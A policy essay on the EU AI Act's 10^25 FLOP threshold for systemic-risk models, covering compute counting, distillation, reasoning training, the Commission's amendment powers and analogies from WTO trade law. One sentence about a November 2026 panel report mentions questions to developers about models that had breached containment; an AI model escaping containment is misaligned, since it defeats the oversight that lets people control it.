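Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the developer trained on, counting repeats. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

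Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

This model is above the EU threshold for systemic risk and below the Californian and Korean ones. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on the same text would take 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The smaller model is general-purpose under the Commission's criterion, but it is not presumed to pose a systemic risk.

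The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters at a time. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for any one token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with the active parameters, well under the EU threshold, and 6.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> with all of them, well over it. The lower figure is right, because inactive parameters add no computation, but an outsider who knows only the model's total size would wrongly place it over the threshold.

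The Commission lets providers choose how to estimate training compute, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. A model reported at 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations could therefore have used 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold.

### What goes into the sum

Article 51 refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Recital 111 says this includes pre-training (the long first stage on general data), fine-tuning (later, shorter training on selected examples) and generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model). The Commission's guidelines give more detail on the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold.

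A provider should count:

- all training that changes the model's own parameters;
- the generation of private synthetic data, including what it throws away (if it generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count);
- the training of any other models whose weights it has merged into this one.

It need not count:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- safety tests and other evaluations;
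- experiments that only taught its staff something;
- the training of a "teacher" model whose abilities it passed on to this one;
- the training of reward models, which score a model's answers while it learns;
- recomputation, where a chip repeats a calculation because storing the result would take too much memory.

For the 10<sup>23</sup> criterion the provider counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, so synthetic data drops out altogether.

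Developers have an interest in counting fewer activities toward training compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI companies, also recommends in *Measuring Training Compute* that developers leave out recomputation and discarded versions and branches of a model. Casper (2025) argues in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that such exclusions let developers omit large parts of their work from the total. Casper would count all the compute a project uses except the compute behind existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society.

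Leaving out recomputation is reasonable because recomputation saves memory without improving the model. That reason doesn't apply to discarded branches, because a company that trains five versions and releases the best gains something from the other four, just as it gains from the 90 samples it rejects, which the Commission counts.

### Models that another company has modified

Companies often adapt each other's models. At the end of 2024, the sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. The Commission applies a model provider's duties only to those whose changes significantly affect a model's generality, capabilities or risk, because it did not want everyone who adapts a model to take on those duties. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into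 the original model.

A third of the original compute is 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for the model trained with 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> for the smaller one, trained with 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. By the formula, both amounts correspond to 5 trillion tokens of extra training, a third of the original text, so companies that modify small models get the same data allowance as those that modify large ones. A company that exceeds the allowance with the larger model becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission, while one that exceeds it with the smaller model must mainly document its changes.

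Many developers keep their compute figures secret. If the adapter cannot find or estimate the original figure, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which comes to 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> for others. For the 20-billion-parameter model, this is 18 times stricter than the ordinary rule, so an adapter can become a model provider because its supplier kept the figure secret.

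The one-third threshold is high if the aim is to catch any real change in ability. Pistillo and Villalobos, writing about the American order, proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute. They reasoned that 2 per cent is the smallest fall in loss that clearly exceeds chance variation, and that achieving it takes 14.4 per cent more compute under their scaling law. Under the same law, a third more compute lowers the loss by about 4 per cent.

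Both calculations assume that a given amount of compute improves a model about as much in extra training as it did in the original training. Sometimes extra training does far more. DeepSeek produced its R1-Zero model by giving a finished base model reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates that this took about a fifth of the compute used to train the base model. The score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent. If another company had done this to DeepSeek's model, the extra compute would have fallen below the one-third threshold, wrongly suggesting that the change was not significant. The Commission could still have found a significant change, because the threshold is only indicative.

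### Too many models above the line

The largest training run of 2023, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, five times the threshold that EU lawmakers agreed that year. By July 2026 the largest run with a public estimate was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The law still presumes that a model trained with just over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP matches the most advanced models, although that is about a fiftieth of Grok 4's estimated compute. The Commission interprets "most advanced" as a level that rises over time, so the presumption becomes less accurate each year.

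*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the range was 45 to 148. Kumar and Manning projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that developers would use 30 to 40 per cent of it to train models for release. They divided that amount among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

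They also tried a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. They forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with little change from year to year. Their median forecast of 165 models above 10<sup>25</sup> is a running total. About 30 models had already passed that threshold when they wrote, so the forecast implies an average of roughly 35 new ones a year, with more in the later years. The fixed threshold would therefore cover a little more than twice as many new models as the relative one over the period, and the gap would widen.

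Epoch AI's published list has 33 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 exceed it. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the list confirms the forecast's starting point but does not test the growth. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens more models would probably cross the threshold within months, which is consistent with the forecast.

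Individual cases on the list are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives figures for 25 of the 33 models, and six of these lie between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so a 30 per cent error could put them below the threshold. Where a company has published nothing, Epoch AI often infers its compute from benchmark scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. This reverses the law's approach, which uses compute to estimate ability. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, considers how officials might verify the runs that companies declare and detect undeclared ones.

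Covering too many models burdens the regulator as well as the companies. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. At the forecast number of models, each staff member would have three to eight to follow. The workload is somewhat lighter than this suggests, because a handful of companies make many of the models and the companies do most of the testing.

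Raising the threshold would help only for a while. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027, with plausible scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. About 30 models had already passed the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by April 2025, so raising it tenfold would have delayed reaching that number by less than two years.

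The lower criterion covers far more models. Epoch AI counted at least 324 above 10<sup>23</sup> in May 2025. In August 2026, AIAL, a Dublin research group, found only 39 of the training-data summaries that the Act requires and thought 20 models lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Most of the gap between the 324 models and the 39 summaries may be lawful, because providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market in August 2025, and developers never offer some models in the EU.

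### Capable models below the line

Pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the threshold, according to an article that Epoch AI wrote with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. The threshold covers Google, so the article may not be impartial, but its evidence is specific enough to assess.

The main example is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with reasoning training added, and Epoch AI guesses that this took less than a tenth of the compute used for the original pre-training. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Part of the gain came from letting o1 use more compute on each answer. The EU's rules count a FLOP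 of reasoning training the same as a FLOP of pre-training, although it may improve a model much more. Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, which also pushes models towards the threshold and partly offsets this undercounting.

Distillation is a bigger gap, because a small "student" model that learns from a large "teacher" ends up much more capable than its own training compute would suggest. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that reusing models this way can reduce compute by up to about a factor of ten. They acknowledge that the experiments behind their figures were not designed to measure this. In one set of results they cite, the best distilled models saved 60 per cent of the compute, a factor of 2.5.

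The two models from the worked example show how the counting rules affect this. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model teaches the 20-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's own training takes 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The teacher uses about two operations per parameter to generate each token.

| What the provider counts | Student's total |
|---|---|
| Student's own training only | 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
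| Also the teacher writing a tenth of the training tokens | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Also the teacher's own training | 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Student's training, with the teacher writing all the tokens | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The Commission's rules give the second or the fourth figure, depending on how much of the text is synthetic and private, so the same small model can fall on either side of the threshold.

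There are reasons to leave the teacher model's training compute out of the student's total. One teacher may have many students, and a company that trains a student on someone else's model may not know how much compute that model's training used. Both reasons are weak when a developer trains a huge teacher, never releases it and sells only the student, a possibility that Pistillo and Villalobos describe. They would apply the rules to any student whose teacher was above the compute threshold.

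A model can also make up for less training by using more compute on each answer, for instance by reasoning at length or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer than the most efficient amount usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, and that in mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more reduces it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. With a hundredfold reduction, a model trained with 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP could match the one trained with 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

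Few companies could afford this for every customer. An attacker who needs one working piece of malicious code might well pay a thousand times the normal price for an answer, so the trade matters most for the misuse that thresholds are supposed to help prevent. None of the thresholds in the table above counts compute at the time of use. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take it into account, but that is difficult because the same model may use a little compute on one question and a thousand times more on the next.

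Giving a model tools can also make it more capable without any additional training compute. OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them, and Anthropic's Claude Code made a general model a much stronger programmer by connecting it to other software.

Finally, companies can deliberately keep models under the threshold. Sandra Wachter, a law professor at Oxford whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, objects that the threshold gives providers a reason to do so "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

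### A first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept these criticisms but reply that a threshold is only meant to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and that other evidence then determines how risky they are. Epoch AI and its co-writers make this argument, adding that officials can audit compute after training and compare it across companies. They also expect the most advanced abilities to keep appearing first in the models trained with the most compute.

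Compute thresholds rest on the expectation that dangerous abilities will appear in the models trained with the most compute. This is an empirical assumption, and a good one for new abilities. It is less reliable for later models, because once one developer has shown that something is possible, others can achieve it with much less compute by using better methods or distillation. A threshold that catches the first model with a dangerous ability may therefore miss later models that have it too.

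If a compute threshold serves only as a filter, false alarms are tolerable as long as the second look is quick and easy. Misses are worse, because nobody takes a second look at a model that the filter let through. To correct these errors, the AI Act lets providers contest their classification and lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. But providers have a strong incentive to contest, while designation depends on a small staff noticing the right model among hundreds. The filter argument therefore supports a fairly low threshold with classifications that are easy to contest, and gives little support to a high one. It also assumes that the Commission decides contested cases promptly, which its guidelines do not guarantee.

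### Other ways to draw the line

Regulators could test what a model can do. The AI Act already uses capability as its criterion and treats compute only as grounds for presuming it, and the Commission may add benchmarks by delegated act. An early draft of California's SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, combined capability and compute by covering any model that performed as well as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. A model that reached the same ability with less compute, through better training methods, would still have qualified. The legislature dropped this wording, and the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the final bill in September 2024, questioning whether rules should depend on a model's cost and compute instead of its risks.

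Tests are also easier to game than a measure of training compute, and they must be updated constantly. A developer cannot run them before training, so it would not know in advance which rules would apply. A model's score depends on the tools and the amount of compute that the testers allow it. Tests work better as a second stage after a compute threshold than as a replacement for it.

A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest training run, is easy to state. The largest figure in Epoch AI's list is 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, for Grok 3, so the threshold would be 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and only six of the 25 models with estimates would exceed it. That would limit the number of models covered. But a company would have to know how much compute its most secretive competitor had used, and its duties could disappear because that competitor had trained something larger. A relative threshold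 makes sense if the law is meant to follow the frontier, as the Act's phrase "most advanced models" suggests, but makes little sense for a specific danger, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is no safer after a rival builds a bigger one.

*Thresholds based on the developer.* SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. Epoch AI suggests going further and regulating organisations as such, which would make it less important to settle what counts as training compute. Such a rule would cover an unreleased teacher model, its students and the company's use of its own models, wherever the compute was used. It would miss a small laboratory, or a well-funded newcomer with no sales, that distilled a dangerous model. Revenue is a worse proxy than compute for what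 a model can do, but it helps regulators avoid burdening university groups, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* suggests that heavy duties could make companies less willing to release models.

### What remains open to interpretation

A court cannot read 10<sup>25</sup> as 10<sup>26</sup> in the way a tribunal could read "commerce" to include tourism, because a number is not a generic term. The Commission has to amend the figure instead. According to Bertuzzi, it had not committed to doing so as of April 2026, though experts and governments had urged it to.

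Unlike the number, the word "training" can cover methods that nobody knew in 2024, because Recital 111 describes training by its purpose, as whatever the developer does to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment. The European Commission calls a full list of such methods infeasible and warns that its exclusions may change as technology evolves. In the teacher-and-student example, the choice between two defensible counting rules changed the total from 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This thirteenfold difference is larger than the tenfold change the Commission would make by raising the threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>.

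The term "model" is just as flexible. The Commission treats everything a provider does after the main pre-training run, including training after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that keeps training an old model with reinforcement learning could therefore push it over the threshold two years after launch. Under this approach, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are one model. A stricter reading of "model" would change both the number of covered models and the compute counted for each.

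Counting the compute a model uses to answer customers' questions after deployment would need an amendment, because nobody would ordinarily call that "training". The Court of Justice could count the compute used to train a teacher model by reinterpreting the term, without an amendment. Its rulings normally apply from the day a law took effect, so a provider that followed the guidelines and left out its teacher's compute could learn from a judgment that it should have notified the Commission years earlier.

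## Amending the rule instead of stretching it

Legislatures and governments can amend a rule's words as well as its numbers, and then nobody has to argue about what the drafters meant. Whether they do depends a good deal on who can start the procedure, how long it takes and what it costs.

The interpretation of a commitment also determines which side must offer concessions to amend it. After the Appellate Body read China's music commitment broadly, China would have had to offer something in return for a narrower commitment. If China had won, the United States would have had to offer something for access to the online market. So when China called renegotiation the proper way to settle the dispute, it was partly arguing about which side should have to make concessions.

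### Buying back a gambling commitment

Article XXI of the GATS lets a member change or withdraw a services commitment once it is three years old. The member must give at least three months' notice, and other members that could lose from the change have 45 days to make a claim. They then negotiate compensation, usually new commitments in other sectors, which all WTO members can use. If they cannot agree, the claimant may ask for arbitration, and the withdrawing member may not change its schedule until it has provided the compensation the arbitrators find due.

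The United States started this procedure in May 2007, two years after it lost the gambling case. It argued that it had included gambling in its schedule by oversight and that no other government could reasonably have expected it to open this market. By then the argument could affect only the compensation it owed, not the meaning of the commitment. Antigua, the European Union, Japan, Canada, India and several others filed claims. In December 2007 the United States settled with the EU, Japan and Canada, among others, by offering commitments on warehousing, technical testing, research and development, and some postal services.

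Seven months is quick for trade diplomacy, and the United States probably gave up little, since American governments had not much wanted to close these sectors. The deal was poor for Antigua, which did not settle. The new commitments were open to Antiguan companies too, but a small island with an online betting industry has little use for access to American warehousing. In separate proceedings over the American failure to comply with the gambling ruling, Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by about $3.4 billion a year, and the arbitrators allowed $21 million.

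A government that regrets an old commitment on legal or medical services because foreign companies now use AI to supply them could use Article XXI in the same way. It would probably owe less compensation if it acted early, while those companies had few customers and their governments could show little measurable loss.

### Nineteen years to update a product list

The Information Technology Agreement has a procedure for updating its list of duty-free products as technology changes. Under paragraph 3 of its annex, the participants meet periodically to review the list and decide "by consensus" whether to add any products. Technological developments are one of the reasons listed for doing so. Any participant can propose a product, but a single objection is enough to block it.

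A first attempt to expand the list failed in 1998. In the dispute over monitors, set-top boxes and printers, the EU argued that new products should not be covered until the review added them, but the review had not yet added any. Peng asked in 2012 whether commitments more than a decade old could still handle commercial realities. That year a group of members began new talks. The group suspended the talks in 2013, largely because China wanted to exclude so many products, and resumed them after China and the United States reached a deal in November 2014. It agreed on 201 products in July 2015 and concluded the expansion that December. World trade in those products was worth about $1.3 trillion a year.

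Even then, the group did not use the consensus rule. More than 50 WTO members signed a new declaration of their own, while India, which had joined the original agreement, stayed out. This was workable because the signatories accounted for about 90 per cent of trade in the products, so few outsiders would benefit from the lower duties without giving anything in return.

The delay supports the panel's decision not to make improved products wait for a review. A company that added a new function to a monitor in 1998 would have waited about eighteen years for duty-free treatment, and would have received it only if governments had put the product on the new list.

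### A moratorium on an undefined term

In May 1998 trade ministers declared that WTO members would continue their practice of not imposing customs duties on "electronic transmissions". The promise was temporary, and ministers have usually renewed it at their conferences, about every two years. They have had far more chances to amend it than the participants in the technology agreement had to amend their list, but they have never agreed on what an electronic transmission is.

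Governments disagree about whether the WTO moratorium on customs duties on "electronic transmissions" covers only the signal or also the content it carries. On the narrow reading, a government could still tax a film or software sent electronically. Indonesia takes this view, and in 2018 it added tariff lines for software and other digital products sent this way, with the duty set at zero for now. The United States and the EU take the broad view. India and South Africa have complained that developing countries lose revenue as films, books and games that used to arrive on discs and paper move online. Any losses could grow if companies send design files to 3D printers instead of shipping finished parts.

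Renewal requires consensus, and the vague term makes consensus easier because governments that disagree about its meaning can accept the same text. A definition would force one side to give way. Ministers have therefore had to decide at each deadline whether to keep the moratorium, but not what it covers.

In 2024, WTO members extended their moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions until their next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and specified that it would then expire. After that, protection from these duties depends on a new consensus or on the many regional trade agreements that ban them.

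### What the European Commission can change by itself

These trade procedures are slow mainly because many governments have to agree. The AI Act avoids that problem for its compute threshold by letting the European Commission change it without a new law. Other parts of the EU's AI rules are harder to change.

| Part of the rules | Who can change it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions in Article 3, such as "AI system" | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Whenever they agree on an amending law |
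| Threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Commission, by delegated act | "When necessary" |
| Criteria for designating models, in Annex XIII | Commission, by delegated act | No fixed date |
| List of high-risk uses, in Annex III | Commission, by delegated act | After a yearly review |
| Criterion of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Commission, by revising its guidelines | No fixed date |

Before it adopts a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from the member states. The act then takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. A new threshold could therefore apply less than a year after the Commission decides on it. Only the Commission can start the process, but national governments can lobby for a change, and together in the Council they can block one.

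Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission therefore has a duty to act, but largely decides when. The paragraph gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments, and these can be reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more companies cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the law is meant to cover only a few leading models.

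The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, favours that second aim. It says updates should ensure that the threshold continues "to single out the most advanced models". It also mentions possible additional thresholds, which might let the Commission respond to both developments at once.

### The threshold debate, July 2025 to December 2026

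Before companies' duties began on 2 August 2025, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to raise the compute threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>, by that date if possible. The submission objected that a compute threshold covers too many models and also overlooks large gains that developers achieve with little compute. A higher threshold would cover fewer models but overlook more of those gains. To address the gains, the submission proposed capability tests as an "optional alternative", which a company would presumably choose only when the result favored it.

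The Commission seemed ready to update the threshold that summer. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it would brief the member states on its plan on 18 September. France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who has often warned about AI's dangers, also supported a revision, along with a way to rebut the classification. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider plan to simplify EU digital law.

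In October 2025 the Commission's research centre released six outside studies on how to identify and classify general-purpose models. The following February, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The first priority was procedural rules for enforcing model providers' duties. The note moved work on the criteria for systemic risk to a lower-priority list, and it was unclear whether the Commission still meant to finish that work in 2026.

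The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes all amendments up to 27 July 2026, still set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to fine companies that ignored the duties attached to that threshold. Its November report on a meeting of the AI Act's scientific panel mentions the first enforcement actions under the Act and questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment, but no change to the threshold.

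The Commission changed a number in its own guidelines much faster, in a few months. Its working paper of early 2025 proposed about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP as the sign that a model is general-purpose, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts. The final version in July raised this tenfold, to 10<sup>23</sup>. The change was easier because the guidelines were still a draft and are not binding, but it had roughly the effect that industry wanted for the higher threshold.

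### Correcting the threshold one model at a time

While the number stays fixed, the Commission can correct wrong classifications case by case. A provider can contest its model's classification by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones, which becomes easier every year for the same model.

A successful challenge frees one model from duties that a higher threshold would lift from all similar models, but it takes more work, because the provider has to assemble evidence and officials have to assess it. The duties end only when the European Commission accepts the argument, according to its answers to common questions. The Commission may also set conditions for reassessing the model later.

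The opposite correction, bringing in capable models below the threshold, depends on the Commission finding them. Under Annex XIII it can consider a model's size, training data, test performance, autonomy, access to tools and reach. It presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The scientific panel can start the process with a formal alert, but its members were not in place until June 2026. Under Article 52, a provider must wait at least six months after designation before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

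The wording of the Act suggests that companies should do more of this work. Training compute above 10<sup>25</sup> only creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, so Article 52 obliges the provider of any model with those capabilities to notify the Commission, however much compute was used. Yet the Commission says in its published answers that it does not expect providers below 10<sup>25</sup> to notify it unless it has designated their model. This gives companies certainty, but it makes the presumption work almost like a boundary, so an outdated threshold does more damage than it would under the Act's wording alone.

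### What the 2026 amending regulation changed

The EU did amend the AI Act in 2026, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. The Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, as the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026) records, and the Council approved the text on 29 June. The regulation bears the date 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later. (The European Parliament's research timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date, which is before either institution had voted.)

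The procedure took eight months, even though the negotiations broke down once. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* reports that the main dispute was about machinery and medical devices, which the centre-right in Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted to leave to the laws for those sectors. The negotiators had a strong reason to return, because the rules for high-risk AI would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026, before the technical standards that companies needed were ready.

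Most of the regulation concerns dates and paperwork, including the delay to the high-risk rules, which lasts until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly bought time. That is a fair description of the regulation's effect on the Act's basic definitions, since it left "AI system", "general-purpose AI model" and the threshold unchanged. The Commission's preliminary view is that the existing definitions are "sufficient" to cover AI agents.

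The regulation did rewrite one definition that affects which products count as high-risk. A "safety component" is a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Lawmakers thought this covered too much, so they specified that a part fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. An explanatory recital excludes software meant only for convenience or better performance.

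The new sentence limits only one half of the definition. Suppose a lift manufacturer uses AI to adjust the lift's speed and save electricity. The software has no safety function under the new wording, but if a fault in it could injure passengers, it still falls under the other half, which covers components whose failure endangers people. Read on its own, the definition therefore narrows less than the recital suggests, although Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* describes the change as a narrowing.

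The regulation also prohibits using AI to make realistic intimate images, videos or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The 2024 Act had not mentioned either practice. Apps that produce fake nude pictures had always met the definition of an AI system, but none of the Act's existing prohibitions clearly covered them, so a broader reading of "AI system" would not have helped. The Commission's summary of its original proposal does not mention these bans, but the final text includes them, and they have applied since 2 December 2026.

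Lawmakers defined the first ban by its effect, without specifying a technique. The wording "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" leaves room for formats that do not yet exist. A company that sells a general image generator can also break the rule if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it and the company has not taken reasonable precautions.

A list of techniques also returned, in a less important place. A new annex of codes for AI systems includes codes for their underlying technologies, and the Commission can amend it by delegated act, as it could have amended the list in its 2021 draft. Officials use the codes to decide which inspection bodies are competent to assess which products. If the list misses a new technique, the law still covers the product, but choosing an inspector will probably take longer.

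### California's yearly review

Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of a frontier model and of covered developers by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and recommend whether and how the legislature should change them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. A test based on compute does fairly well on the first two criteria and badly on the third, because many developers keep their compute figures secret.

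The department can only recommend a different number. The threshold will remain 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless the legislature passes another bill and the governor signs it. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset the thresholds by regulation. The legislature left that power out of SB 53 but did add a regular public report, which the AI Act does not require for the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in particular.

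### Why a power to update goes unused

The Commission did not use its power under Article 51(3) in the period when the case for using it was strongest. Governments, companies and at least one prominent safety researcher had asked for a revision, and the Commission needed nobody's prior consent. A difficult procedure can't be the main reason for the delay, since the EU passed an amending law in the same period.

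The threshold has stayed the same partly because companies want fewer models covered, while research on distillation and reasoning suggests that a compute threshold already misses capable ones. Raising it to 10<sup>26</sup> would satisfy the companies, but the Commission would then have to designate, one by one, any models between the old and new thresholds that still worried it. Lowering it would add hundreds of models to the work of a small office. Leaving it alone upsets nobody very much, particularly as providers can contest their own cases.

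Legal certainty matters too. Bertuzzi describes the threshold as a test of how adaptability fits with predictability, and a company that has booked its chips for next year has some reason to prefer an outdated number to an unpredictable one. Any new figure would also soon be outdated. But these are reasons to update the threshold on a known schedule, rather than never.

The lack of a deadline probably matters most. After their talks collapsed, the negotiators on the 2026 regulation came back because high-risk rules that few companies were ready for would otherwise have taken effect within months. Nothing comparable happens if the Commission leaves the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold unchanged for another year. A member state could in theory ask the Court of Justice to rule that the Commission had failed to act, but the words "when necessary" would make such a case hard to win.

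A deadline would not guarantee a good update, as the ministers showed when they kept renewing their promise on "electronic transmissions" without defining the term. But the Commission would have to reach a view if the Act required it to publish a decision on the threshold, with reasons, every year, even when it changed nothing. The Commission already has to review the list of high-risk uses every year, so this would be a small addition to its work.

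## Technology-neutral or technology-specific drafting

If the AI Act had no compute threshold, the European Commission would have no number to keep up to date, but each company would have to judge whether its own model has "high-impact capabilities", and some would learn from a regulator or a court that they had judged wrongly. Whenever lawmakers write rules about technology, they weigh the work of updating a specific rule against the uncertainty of a neutral one. European officials have long preferred technology-neutral drafting. Reed (2007) found in *The Law of Unintended Consequences* that the term "technology-neutral" first appeared in EU legislative documents in 1998 and that officials had used it in almost every proposal on information technology since.

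In a companion article, *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007), Reed asks whether neutrality is really "as desirable as motherhood and apple pie". In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), Koops treats neutrality as a trade-off between making a law abstract enough to last and making it concrete enough for people to know what it requires. The right balance depends on the law's goal, how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty.

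### The case for neutral wording

Supporters of technology-neutral drafting favour it because lawmakers cannot foresee technology. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 seems to support their view, because it applied to any processing of personal data "by automatic means", from punched cards to machines nobody had yet built. Reed found no provision in it that failed to fit the technology of 2007.

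The drafters of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive still made an assumption about how organisations would use computers. They worked from laws of the 1970s, when an organisation had one computer, kept each set of data in one place and let only a few technicians near it. The directive therefore required organisations to notify the authorities of what data they would process and why. By 2007 a university lecturer could start a database of students' progress on a laptop without telling anyone, and Reed thought it almost certain that every large organisation was breaking the notification rules. The drafters also restricted the "transfer" of data to countries with weak protection, thinking of one party handing a copy to another. In *Lindqvist* (2003) the EU's Court of Justice held that putting personal data on a web page was not a transfer, even though anyone in the world could read it.

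The EU's 2000 directive on electronic money went wrong in a similar way. Officials expected people to carry digital coins on chip cards, so they defined electronic money as value "stored on an electronic device". PayPal instead kept its customers' balances on its own books and made payments by changing the entries.

Reed calls such assumptions embedded business models. Meyers and colleagues found something similar in the AI Act, whose drafters assumed a particular chain of suppliers. Britain's Partnership Act of 1890 also embeds a business model, but it has caused little trouble because people had settled how partnerships worked long before Parliament wrote it down. Drafters who cannot foresee how a technology will develop therefore have as much reason to legislate later as to legislate in general terms.

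In *On technology neutral policies for e–identity*, Whitley finds that technology-neutral identity law also works badly when technology changes sharply, as with zero-knowledge systems, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. A duty to "check the customer's identity" names no technology, but it requires a shop to learn who the customer is even when the shop only needs to know that the customer is over eighteen.

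Neutral wording also spares the legislature from amending the law, which is often slow. In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws*, Ohm (2010) sees the need to amend as an advantage, because when a law that names a technology goes out of date, legislators have to debate the new technology in public before the police can use the old powers on it.

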